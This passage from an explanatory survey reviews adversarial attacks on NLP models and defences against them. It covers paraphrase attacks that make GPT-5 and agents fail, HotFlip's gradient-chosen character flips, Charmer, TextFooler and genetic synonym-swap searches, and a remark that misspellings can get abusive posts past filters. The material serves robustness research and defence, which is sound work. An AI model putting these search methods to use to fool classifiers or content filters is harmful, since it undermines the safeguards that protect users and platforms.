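Thakur and colleagues also argue that strong models depend the most on wording, because they lose more correct answers than they gain after rewording. A ceiling effect explains much of that pattern, since a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points.

Deliberate search can still find paraphrases that make stronger models answer incorrectly. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a paraphrasing model for rewriting factual questions so that another model got them wrong. A language model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. On questions from one collection that GPT-5 had answered correctly, a single paraphrase produced a wrong answer 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases did so for 26.0% of the questions.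 For the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 36.8% and 73.7%.

Rewording can also disrupt models that act on instructions. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), paraphrasing commands in a simulated household cut success rates by 21% to 52%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on such tasks fell from 95.8% to 61.8%. A general model twice its size fell from 82.1% to 60.1%, so most of the benefit of the special training disappeared when the wording changed.

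### Training large models on paraphrases

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases and then tested it on rewordings by other models, which is the kind of test that Iyyer and colleagues' experiment lacked. A question counted as correct only if the model answered all its valid paraphrases correctly. The training questions came from SimpleQuestions, and PopQA is a separate collection. The figures are percentages:

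| Test paraphrases written by | SimpleQuestions, before | After | PopQA, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training paraphraser | 6.1 | 16.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3 | 18.7 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 12.9 |

The gains are as large with unfamiliar paraphrasers as with the familiar one, so the model didn't just learn one system's style. They are smaller on PopQA. Although the model became more dependable across wordings, the share of questions it got right in at least one wording fell in every case, by between 1.3 and 6.1 points. Since the comparison is with the original model, some of the gain could come from fine-tuning on factual questions rather than from the paraphrases.

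Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate each question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stays the same. Choi measures how much a model's accuracy on a question varies across three wordings. The table converts his logarithmic scores back into average standard deviations, where 0 means no variation:

| Model and subject | Variation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
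|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 0.22 | 0.16 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 0.26 | 0.20 | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 0.16 | 0.14 | 69.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.15 | 0.16 | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 0.04 | 0.03 | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Llama improves most in consistency, but Choi had kept only questions on which Llama was already inconsistent, so almost any change to the model would have made it look more consistent on them. The results for Mistral and Qwen are fairer evidence, and their gains are small. Llama's mathematics score also shows that a model can become less accurate while becoming more consistent.

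A model could even become perfectly consistent by ignoring the wording altogether. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) includes a check for this in robots that follow written commands. It compares a robot's success with the right instruction and with a wrong one:

$$\frac{\text{success with the right instruction}-\text{success with a wrong one}}{\text{success with the right instruction}}$$

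If a robot completes a task 90% of the time with the right instruction and 85% of the time with a wrong one, the wrong instruction lowers its success rate by only about 6% in relative terms. The robot is mostly going by what it sees, so its steady performance on paraphrased instructions is little evidence that it understands them.

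## Using a model's gradients to choose the perturbation

Belinkov and Bisk's typos, Jia and Liang's distractors and Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases are all black-box perturbations. A white-box adversary can use the model's gradients to estimate which change would do the most harm. This is fast enough to produce new adversarial examples throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. Because letters can't change by tiny amounts, some researchers use the gradient to choose among possible edits to the text, while others perturb the vectors inside the model without producing an altered text.

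### Estimating the harm of one changed letter

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that processes news stories one character at a time. The classifier represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the character. Replacing "a" with "b" changes the 1 in the position for "a" to 0 and the 0 in the position for "b" to 1.

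The gradient gives a slope for every entry in these lists, including the entries for letters that aren't in the text. If J is the loss and x with subscripts i and j is the vector for the j-th character of word i, the estimated effect of flipping that character from a to b is

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

One run of the model and one gradient calculation give all the slopes, so the program can rank every possible flip without trying any of them. Testing every flip in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 runs (200 × 69).

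In one of their examples, a story describes Soweto marking its 100th birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gives the correct topic, world news, a probability of 57%. Suppose the slopes for the word "mood" were as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Flip | Slope for old letter | Slope for new letter | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| mood → bood | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| mood → mooP | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
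| mood → moon | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The flip to "moon" has the highest estimate, but HotFlip rejects any flip that produces a word in the vocabulary, because a new word could change the meaning, so it chooses "mooP" instead. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct topic's probability, so it starts at 0.56. Adding 0.9 gives 1.46, which corresponds to a probability of 23%.

Given "mooP", the classifier put 95% on science and technology, so the probability of world news was at most 5% and the actual loss was at least 3.0. The estimate can be very inaccurate because a slope describes the effect of a tiny change, while a flip is a full step from 0 to 1.

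The search only needs estimates that rank the flips roughly correctly. In *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) flipped one letter in every word of their German test sentences and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the same order. The result is moderately encouraging, but it compares totals for whole sentences, while the search must rank flips within one sentence.

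### Several flips, insertions and deletions

One flip is often not enough, and the slopes change after each flip, so HotFlip recalculates them. If x₀ is the original text, and x₁ and x₂ are the texts after one and two changes, the score for a series of three changes, c₁ to c₃, is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{\partial J(x_{k-1})}{\partial c_k}$$

Each term estimates the effect of making one change to the text produced by the earlier changes. A greedy search takes the flip with the highest estimate at each step, while a beam search keeps several of the highest-scoring series of flips. Suppose flip A scores 0.9 and flip B scores 0.8, but the best follow-up adds only 0.2 after A and 0.6 after B. The greedy search takes A and ends with a total of 1.1, while a beam search that keeps both A and B finds the series with a total of 1.4.

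A beam search of width b with a limit of r flips needs on the order of b × r model runs and as many gradient calculations. The translation study improved the ranking by using the true loss, already computed, for the changes made so far and estimating only the effect of the next one.

HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a chain of flips. Deleting the first letter of "ships" turns s into h, h into i, i into p, p into s, and the final s into a blank. HotFlip adds up the estimates for these five flips. Longer chains tend to have larger totals, so it divides the total by the length of the combined change vector, which is √(2N) for N flips. The divisor is √10 for "ships", compared with √2 for a single flip.

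### Attacking and training a news classifier

The classifier was trained on 120,000 news stories on four topics. HotFlip, using a beam of width 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters, made it choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence for more than nine in ten stories. When any confidence above 50% counted as a success, HotFlip changed only 4.18% of the characters on average. About 80% of its edits were flips, and it deleted letters twice as often as it inserted them.

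Most of the altered stories seem valid. Crowd workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on clean stories and 85.71% on altered ones that had fooled the classifier.

So few edits may be enough to mislead a character-level model because, unlike a word-level model, it computes a different vector for every misspelling, and that vector can land near an unrelated word. For example, flipping one character to turn "local" into "loral" made "moral" the nearest word, and inserting an exclamation mark in "past" moved its vector close to "pasturing".

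Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained new classifiers on adversarial examples. To save time, they flipped 20% of the characters at once after a single gradient calculation. The tests still used the slower beam search, restricted to flips:

| Perturbation in training | Error on clean text | Attack success | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% | – |
| Random letter changes | 8.60% | 95.63% | 3% |
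| Perturbed character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% | 30% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the success rate counts only stories the classifier gets right before the attack. HotFlip training recovers about ten times as much of the loss as training on random letter changes, and it lowers the error on clean text. But the attack still succeeds more than two thirds of the time. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weaker search used in training, since a model that learns to resist one search can still fail against a better one.

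They also tried replacing whole words in film reviews. Because they set strict limits to preserve the meaning, they found only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had got right.

### Random and chosen edits in translation

In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same kind of system as Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN, again translating TED talks into English. Gradients hardly help if the aim is only to lower the BLEU score, because random edits already leave it little room to fall. One random flip in every French word reduced the score to 6.98, and one flip chosen by gradient reduced it to 4.27. The scores were 4.85 for random insertions and 4.74 for chosen ones. In German, random swaps did slightly more harm than chosen ones.

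Gradients matter more when the attacker has a specific aim. The study cites a case from 2017 in which Facebook's software translated an Arabic "good morning" as "attack them", and police arrested the man who had written it. A wrong word like that is much worse than gibberish, so Ebrahimi and colleagues designed two attacks on single words:

- **Removing a word:** the search raises the loss for that word alone and ignores the rest of the translation. Changing "Auguste" to "Afuiguste" made a woman's name come out as "Rutgers" instead of "Augustine".
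- **Replacing a word:** the search lowers the loss for a new word of the attacker's choosing. Changing "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut" turned "therapist" into "psychopath".

The gradient search changed an average of 1.9 characters in a French sentence to remove a word from its translation, compared with 7.7 for random edits. It ran the model about a quarter as often as the random method, but calculating the gradients made the total time similar. Replacing a word in the translation is much harder. The success rate when the new word was the model's 100th choice for that position was less than a tenth of the rate when it was the second choice.

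Some of the replacement examples are not valid. To turn "competition" into "throwaway", the search changed "Wettbewerb" to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", which no German reader would recognise. The 20% limit on changed characters applied to the whole sentence, so the search could make all its changes in one word.

### Training on random or worst-case edits

For training, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the most harmful edit for every word at the same time, from a single gradient calculation. This made training take about three times as long as usual. They matched the proportions of flips, insertions, deletions and swaps to those in Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors, and mixed the perturbed sentences with clean ones. For comparison, they trained another model on random edits in the same proportions. The French BLEU scores were:

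| Training | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typos | Fully scrambled | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Scrambled, typos and natural errors | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
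| Chosen edits, scrambled and natural errors | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on chosen edits protects against random edits as well as training on random edits does, with both recovering 84% of the loss. But training on random edits recovers only 26% of the loss from chosen edits, compared with 83% for training on chosen edits. The pattern is the same in German and Czech, and it matches Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that random noise is a poor defence against adversarial images.

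The 83% probably overstates the benefit of adversarial training, because the test used the same quick search as the training. The news classifier's test used a stronger search than its training did, and the classifier recovered only about 30%.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of edit that the search can make. The model trained on chosen edits scores 7.78 on fully scrambled words, barely better than the original model. It recovers 24% of the score lost to natural errors in French and 31% in German. Karpukhin and colleagues recovered 28% and 50% with simple random errors, on similar tests but with a newer kind of system. A system that only has to cope with ordinary misspellings may therefore not need gradients.

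The new model, in the last row, has the best average over the six tests. Two of those tests use edits that were not in the older mixture of scrambled words, typos and natural errors, so the average favours the new model. The model trained on the older mixture is still slightly better on natural errors and keyboard typos, but the new model is better on clean text.

### Correcting the spelling first

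Another approach is to correct the input and leave the classifier unchanged. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word recogniser in front of a classifier of film reviews. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears between them, then uses the surrounding words to predict the correct spelling. Swapping two inner letters therefore doesn't change the word's representation.

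The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, pass it to a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replace it with a neutral word such as "a".

The adversary could swap, drop, add or mistype one inner letter of any word with at least four letters, apart from very common words. It used no gradients and simply tried every permitted edit until the classifier failed. For a second edit, it kept the most damaging first edit and searched again. The table gives accuracies for BERT in per cent:

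| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits | Share of one-edit loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | – |
| Training on random edits | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 | −11% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3% |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 48% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 50% |
| Recogniser with larger backup | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 61% |
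| Recogniser with neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66% |

A single well-chosen typo halves BERT's accuracy at classifying sentiment, although people still recognised the sentiment of 48 out of 50 reviews that had fooled a classifier. Adversarial training hardly helps. Pruthi and colleagues observed that the trained models made few errors on the training examples but failed when the adversary misspelled other words. A word recogniser learns spelling directly and can learn from text without sentiment labels.

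The most accurate recogniser, which uses the larger backup, gets 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the one that uses the neutral word, yet it protects BERT less. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which reflects how many different inputs an attacker can produce for the classifier. If an attacker tries n misspellings of a word and u different results reach the classifier, the sensitivity is the average of u/n. An attacker with fewer different results to try is less likely to find a harmful one. For models such as BERT, sensitivity is 30.3% when unknown words pass through unchanged, 14.7% with the larger backup and 11.3% with the neutral word.

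On a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, using the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84%, because it replaced some correctly spelled names. But when the text contained two edits, it raised accuracy from 31% to 82.5%.

This defence also depends on the attacker keeping to the rules, but a spammer has no reason to leave the first letter of a word alone. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) attacked the defence with Charmer, a search that tests which positions in the text matter most and then tries every character there. Under rules like those of 2019, but with up to ten edits, Charmer succeeded against 70% of the reviews. When it could also change first letters, it succeeded against 99%. With no restrictions, it succeeded against all of them, using 1.3 edits on average.

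Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success with adversarial training than Pruthi and colleagues did. They ran Charmer throughout training to find a harmful edit for the current model, and the success rate of one-edit attacks fell from 64.0% to 20.3%. One of several differences between the methods is that Pruthi and colleagues added a random selection of successful attacks in rounds, so their model had fewer chances to learn from fresh ones. With Charmer, clean accuracy fell by 5.2 points, and the training didn't help against attacks that replace whole words.

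All these figures depend on how well the adversary searches. *Certified robustness* is a stricter goal. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) defines it as a guarantee that the classifier's answer stays correct for every text within a given number of insertions, deletions and replacements.

### Perturbing word vectors

Searching through real edits is unnecessary if the perturbed input doesn't have to be text. Miyato and colleagues put the word embeddings of a whole review into one long vector s and shifted it by

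$$r=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s \log p(y\mid s)$$

Here p is the probability of the correct label y, so the shift goes in the direction that lowers p fastest, and ε sets the length of the shift. If g were (3, 4) and ε were 0.5, the shift would be (−0.3, −0.4). Training lowers the loss on the original and the shifted review together.

A model could make this method ineffective by learning embeddings so large that a shift of length ε has little effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance.

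They also used a version that needs no labels, called virtual adversarial training. It looks for the shift that changes the model's output most, whether or not the output was right, and trains the model to keep its output steady. It can therefore learn from unlabelled reviews. These are the error rates on a set of 25,000 clean film reviews:

| Training | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
| Random shifts, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
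| Adversarial shifts, labelled reviews | 6.21% |
| Random shifts, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial shifts, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

Adversarial perturbations lowered the error by about one percentage point more than random ones, whether or not the training included unlabelled reviews. Gains on other datasets were mostly smaller. On short film-review snippets, virtual adversarial training raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, possibly because the unlabelled text outweighed the few labelled examples.

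The shifts improve clean scores partly because they make it harder for a model to fit accidental details of its training examples, and partly because they improve the embeddings. Ordinary pretraining gives opposites similar vectors, so "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good". If a small shift can turn one into the other, the model does badly on the shifted reviews, so training pushes the two words apart. After adversarial training, "bad" was the 19th-nearest word to "good".

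Perturbing word vectors may help most with rare words, because their embeddings get little ordinary training. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, found support for this on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Perturbing BERT's word vectors raised F1 by 0.9 points on the passages with the fewest rare words and by 2.2 points on those with the most.

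*RanAT4BIE* (2025) contrasts these results with computer vision, where adversarial training made models more robust but less accurate on clean images. It also describes a hypothesis that training on one task damages the general knowledge a model gained in pretraining, and that adversarial training limits the damage. The contrast may also arise partly because Miyato and colleagues chose the ε that worked best on held-back clean reviews, whereas a defence against an attacker has to use shifts as large as the attacker's. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained against real edits, and their clean accuracy fell.

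### Whether perturbed vectors protect against real changes

Perturbing vectors gives little protection against typos. In the HotFlip experiment it recovered 11% of the loss. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, tested the method with LoRA, a technique that adapts a large model by training a small number of added parameters. They trained on 1,000 clean examples of a task in which the model classifies how two words are related:

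| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.81 | 60.67 | 56.82 | 68.51 |
| Perturbed vectors | 89.83 | 60.84 | 57.22 | 68.66 |
| Perturbed vectors and chosen typos | 89.61 | 65.14 | 62.80 | 72.54 |

Training on perturbed vectors alone raises accuracy on misspelled words by less than half a point. A missing letter can split a word into different subwords, which moves its representation much further than the small shifts used in training. Cohen and colleagues therefore also added typos to the training text, using the gradient to choose the most harmful single-character change, much as HotFlip does. This raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, still less than a fifth of the accuracy lost to misspellings.

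Perturbing the vectors sometimes greatly improved accuracy on clean text. On a small set of banking questions, it raised LoRA's accuracy by 23.6 points, but that of ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, by only 1.3. Cohen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training works better when a model has fewer parameters to adjust. But their default shifts were tiny (ε = 0.0001), so the large gain may be partly because the original LoRA model was poorly trained. They also found the method less effective when models had to write answers, so they switched to generating several rewordings with GPT-5.2 and choosing the most harmful one.

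For distracting sentences, two studies by overlapping teams reached different conclusions. In 2019, Yang and colleagues concluded that perturbing word vectors "helps little" against them. Two years later, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings*, reported that it made a model more robust. They also introduced a variant, PQAT, that applies the same shift to every occurrence of a word in the passage and a separate shift to its occurrences in the question. Both studies trained on SQuAD without distractors. The F1 scores were:

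| Model | Training | Clean | AddSent | AddOneSent | Share of AddSent loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | Ordinary | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 | – |
| | Perturbed vectors | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 | 8% |
| RoBERTa, 2021 | Ordinary | 91.5 | 59.7 | 68.8 | – |
| | Perturbed vectors | 92.1 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 11% |
| | PQAT | 92.3 | 64.7 | 73.6 | 16% |

The 2019 and 2021 papers differ less in their results than in their conclusions. The 2019 paper compares the gain on AddSent with the model's general improvement. Training removed about 13% of the errors on clean paragraphs but only 6% of those on AddSent, so the model became better at reading without becoming especially resistant to distractors. By the same calculation, standard vector perturbation in the 2021 paper removed 7% of the clean errors, 9% of those on AddSent and 12% of those on AddOneSent, which suggests a little extra resistance.

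The extra resistance is small and may come from the newer method, which used two gradient steps instead of one to find each shift, or from the different model. By comparison, Wang and Bansal recovered more than 80% of the AddSent loss by training on varied distractors. Training on small shifts to the words already in a paragraph does not train a model to reject an added sentence that almost answers the question.

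## Swapping words while keeping the meaning

When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced whole words under strict limits on meaning, they fooled their film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Within two years, other researchers reported success rates above 90% for word replacement. But in later studies, people judged that most of the new words changed the meaning, and stricter limits brought the success rates back down.

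### Corrupted words as training material

Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity*, had already swapped words during training, with no attacker in mind. They corrupted sentences in four ways:

| Method | What became of "The cat sat on the mat." |
|---|---|
| Reorder the sentence with a grammar | On the mat sat the cat. |
| Delete less important parts | The cat sat on |
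| Replace words with WordNet synonyms | The kat sat on the flatness. |
| Replace words with neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | The pet stood onto the mat. |

Counter-fitted embeddings are word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Several later attacks take their substitute words from these embeddings. The WordNet sentence has a different problem, because the program ignored the sense in which a word was used. "Flatness" is a synonym of "mat" only when "mat" means a dull finish.

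The program drew new corruptions in every epoch. Training on a mixture of all four raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.4% on film reviews and from 82.6% to 84.3% on customer reviews. Even the strange WordNet swaps helped when used alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the swaps improved the model's embeddings. Training on them changed the nearest word to "superior" from "inferior" to "exceptional". But heavy use of the counter-fitted neighbours cut accuracy on film reviews to 76.2%. All these tests used ordinary text, so they don't show whether the training would have helped against an attacker.

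### Searching for a harmful combination

An attacker who may replace any word has far too many options to try them all. If each of n words has k substitutes, the text has (k + 1)ⁿ versions. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that a typical film review in the IMDB dataset has about 10³¹ permitted versions.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, to search for word replacements that fool a classifier. The algorithm makes 60 copies of the text and changes one word in each. The new word must be one of the old word's eight nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings, and a language model filters out candidates that fit the context badly. The copies that most raise the probability of a wrong answer are the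 most likely to become parents. Each child takes its words at random from two parents and then gets one more replacement. The search stops when a copy fools the classifier or after 20 generations.

The genetic algorithm fooled a sentiment classifier on 97% of the reviews that the classifier had originally labelled correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Repeatedly making the best single replacement, without combining candidate texts, succeeded on only 52%. In one review, changing "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and replacing three other words switched the classifier's verdict from negative to positive.

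TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is simpler and faster. It is also black-box, but it needs the classifier's probabilities. It works in four steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the probability of the correct label falls. Rank the words by this drop, leaving out common function words such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, list up to 50 near-synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings.
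3. Reject any that are a different part of speech, or that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector.
4. Try the rest. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, use the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label, and go on to the next word.

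If F(X) is the probability of the correct label for text X, the importance of word w is

$$I(w)=F(X)-F(X\setminus w)$$

with an extra term when the deletion alone changes the answer. Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that "a truly dreadful film" is negative, 88% sure without "truly" and 55% sure without "dreadful". The two words score 0.02 and 0.35, so TextFooler starts with "dreadful".

These are the results for BERT:

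| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Runs of the model per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp business reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Much of the attack's success depends on how it ranks the words to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the short film reviews right.

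### Asking people about the meaning

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, showed crowd workers the original and altered texts side by side and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). According to a grammar checker, half of TextFooler's texts and about a third of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which alters the sentiment, so a classifier that labels the new version negative is arguably correct.

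They then tightened TextFooler's limits. The limits use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. From further surveys, Morris and colleagues set the minimum at 0.9 for a word and its replacement and at 0.98 for the whole text. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error. The search itself stayed the same:

| Test | Meaning rating before | After | Attack success before | After |
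|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI, another entailment test | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity reduces the attack's success the most. Removing it raised the success rate on the five tests to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added at most 1.8 percentage points. Some of the attacks that still succeed with the limits in place expose real failures in the model. In one review, changing "skip the film" to "skip the films" changed BERT's answer.

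Looser limits also explain why TextFooler appeared to be a better attack than its predecessor, a genetic search. When both attacks used the original limits, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, on 95.0% of short film reviews compared with TextFooler's 91.1%, although it ran the model over 40 times as often. Published success rates are therefore nearly useless for comparing attacks unless the limits match. Even the limits are uncertain, since Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, whereas two later studies that tested the attack put it at 0.5.

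A year later, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a harsher conclusion in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. Workers rated single replacements, shown within a few words of context, and agreed at least somewhat that the meaning survived for 24% of TextFooler's replacements. The figure was 13% for PWWS, which uses WordNet. It was 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which both use BERT to suggest words that fit the gap but can mean something else.

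An altered text usually contains several replacements. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was acceptable, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

where p(i) is the share of attacks that replace i words and q is the share of acceptable replacements. With q at 24%, an attack that replaces three words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Over all attacks the estimate came to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is where the paper's headline figure of 96% to 99% invalid comes from.

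I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

These estimates are based on 100 replacements per attack, and the formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. If good replacements tend to occur together, because some texts have many words with close synonyms, the formula underestimates how many attacks are valid. Hauser and colleagues argue that it instead overestimates the number, since people probably judge a text more severely when several words have changed.

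TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare each version with the original text instead, keeping the same cut-offs, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on news and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With somewhat stricter cut-offs, it fell to 7.5% on news and 11.1% on Yelp.

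Strict cut-offs also throw out some replacements that people accept, so the success rates of 5% to 15% probably understate how often a valid attack exists. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports the opposite problem, that the usual filters for meaning and grammar are far from sufficient for catching invalid replacements.

### The same label with a different meaning

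The researchers who designed the attacks had run their own human checks, with much better results. In Alzantot and colleagues' study, 92.3% of volunteers' answers matched the original label. Jin and colleagues' judges gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of short film reviews and 85% of entailment pairs.

Both sets of results can be true because they measure different things. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly negative. People kept the original label for the genetic attack's film reviews but rated them only 2.70 for preserving the meaning. If an example is valid when a reader would still give the assigned answer, as with Iyyer and colleagues' paraphrases, most of these examples are valid. On SNLI, TextFooler fooled BERT on about 96% of the pairs BERT had classified correctly. Counting only the 85% of examples that kept their label, the attack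 still succeeded on about four in five pairs.

That is a fair defence of the claim that classifiers fail where people succeed, but not of the stronger claim that classifiers can't cope with synonyms. The label checks were also small, with two judges per item in Jin and colleagues' study, and some labels are doubtful. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in one review, and "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals" in another. Word swaps are especially risky in entailment tasks. Jin and colleagues point out that if the premise mentions a kid, changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" changes the correct answer.

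Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, argue that such attacks are implausible in practice. Someone trying to get an abusive post past a filter rarely has access to the filter's probabilities and would more likely misspell a word or put symbols between its letters.

### A procedure for checking altered texts

The surveys by Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues suggest a workable routine for anyone building a test or a training set:

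1. Take a random sample of about 100 successful attacks for each attack and dataset.
2. Ask people to label the altered texts without seeing the originals, and ask others to label the originals. The difference shows how many labels the attack has spoiled.
3. Show each pair side by side with the changes highlighted, and ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. Asking whether the texts are "similar" inflates the ratings, because two long texts that differ in a few words look similar whatever the words are.
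4. Collect about ten ratings per pair and require an average of at least 4 out of 5. In the 2020 surveys, only about half of the ten judges typically chose the most common answer, so one or two ratings are not enough.
5. Mix in pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch" or "good" and "bad", and discard the work of people who get them wrong. In Hauser and colleagues' trial run, many workers accepted "good" and "bad" until the instructions included an example.
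6. Run a grammar checker on both versions and count the added errors.
7. Set the cut-offs from the ratings, rerun the attack and report its success rate together with the ratings.

At the six cents per rating that Morris and colleagues paid, step 4 costs $60 for each attack and dataset.

### Making adversarial training affordable

Early attempts to train models on these attacks did little to make them more robust. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 adversarial reviews to the training set and saw no gain in robustness, although the model learned to classify nearly all of those reviews correctly. Jin and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews, which recovers 10% of the accuracy lost to the attack, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Morris and colleagues trained five models on each set of examples and found no significant change in robustness. They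 suggest the earlier gain may have been luck, because robustness varied so much between runs.

One obstacle to adversarial training was computing time, since each example takes many runs of the model. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed a faster attack called A2T. It ranks the words by the gradient of the loss, which takes one run and one gradient calculation, whereas TextFooler needs a run for every word. A2T also uses a smaller model to check sentence similarity. In their timing test, TextFooler took 17,268 seconds and A2T took 5,988.

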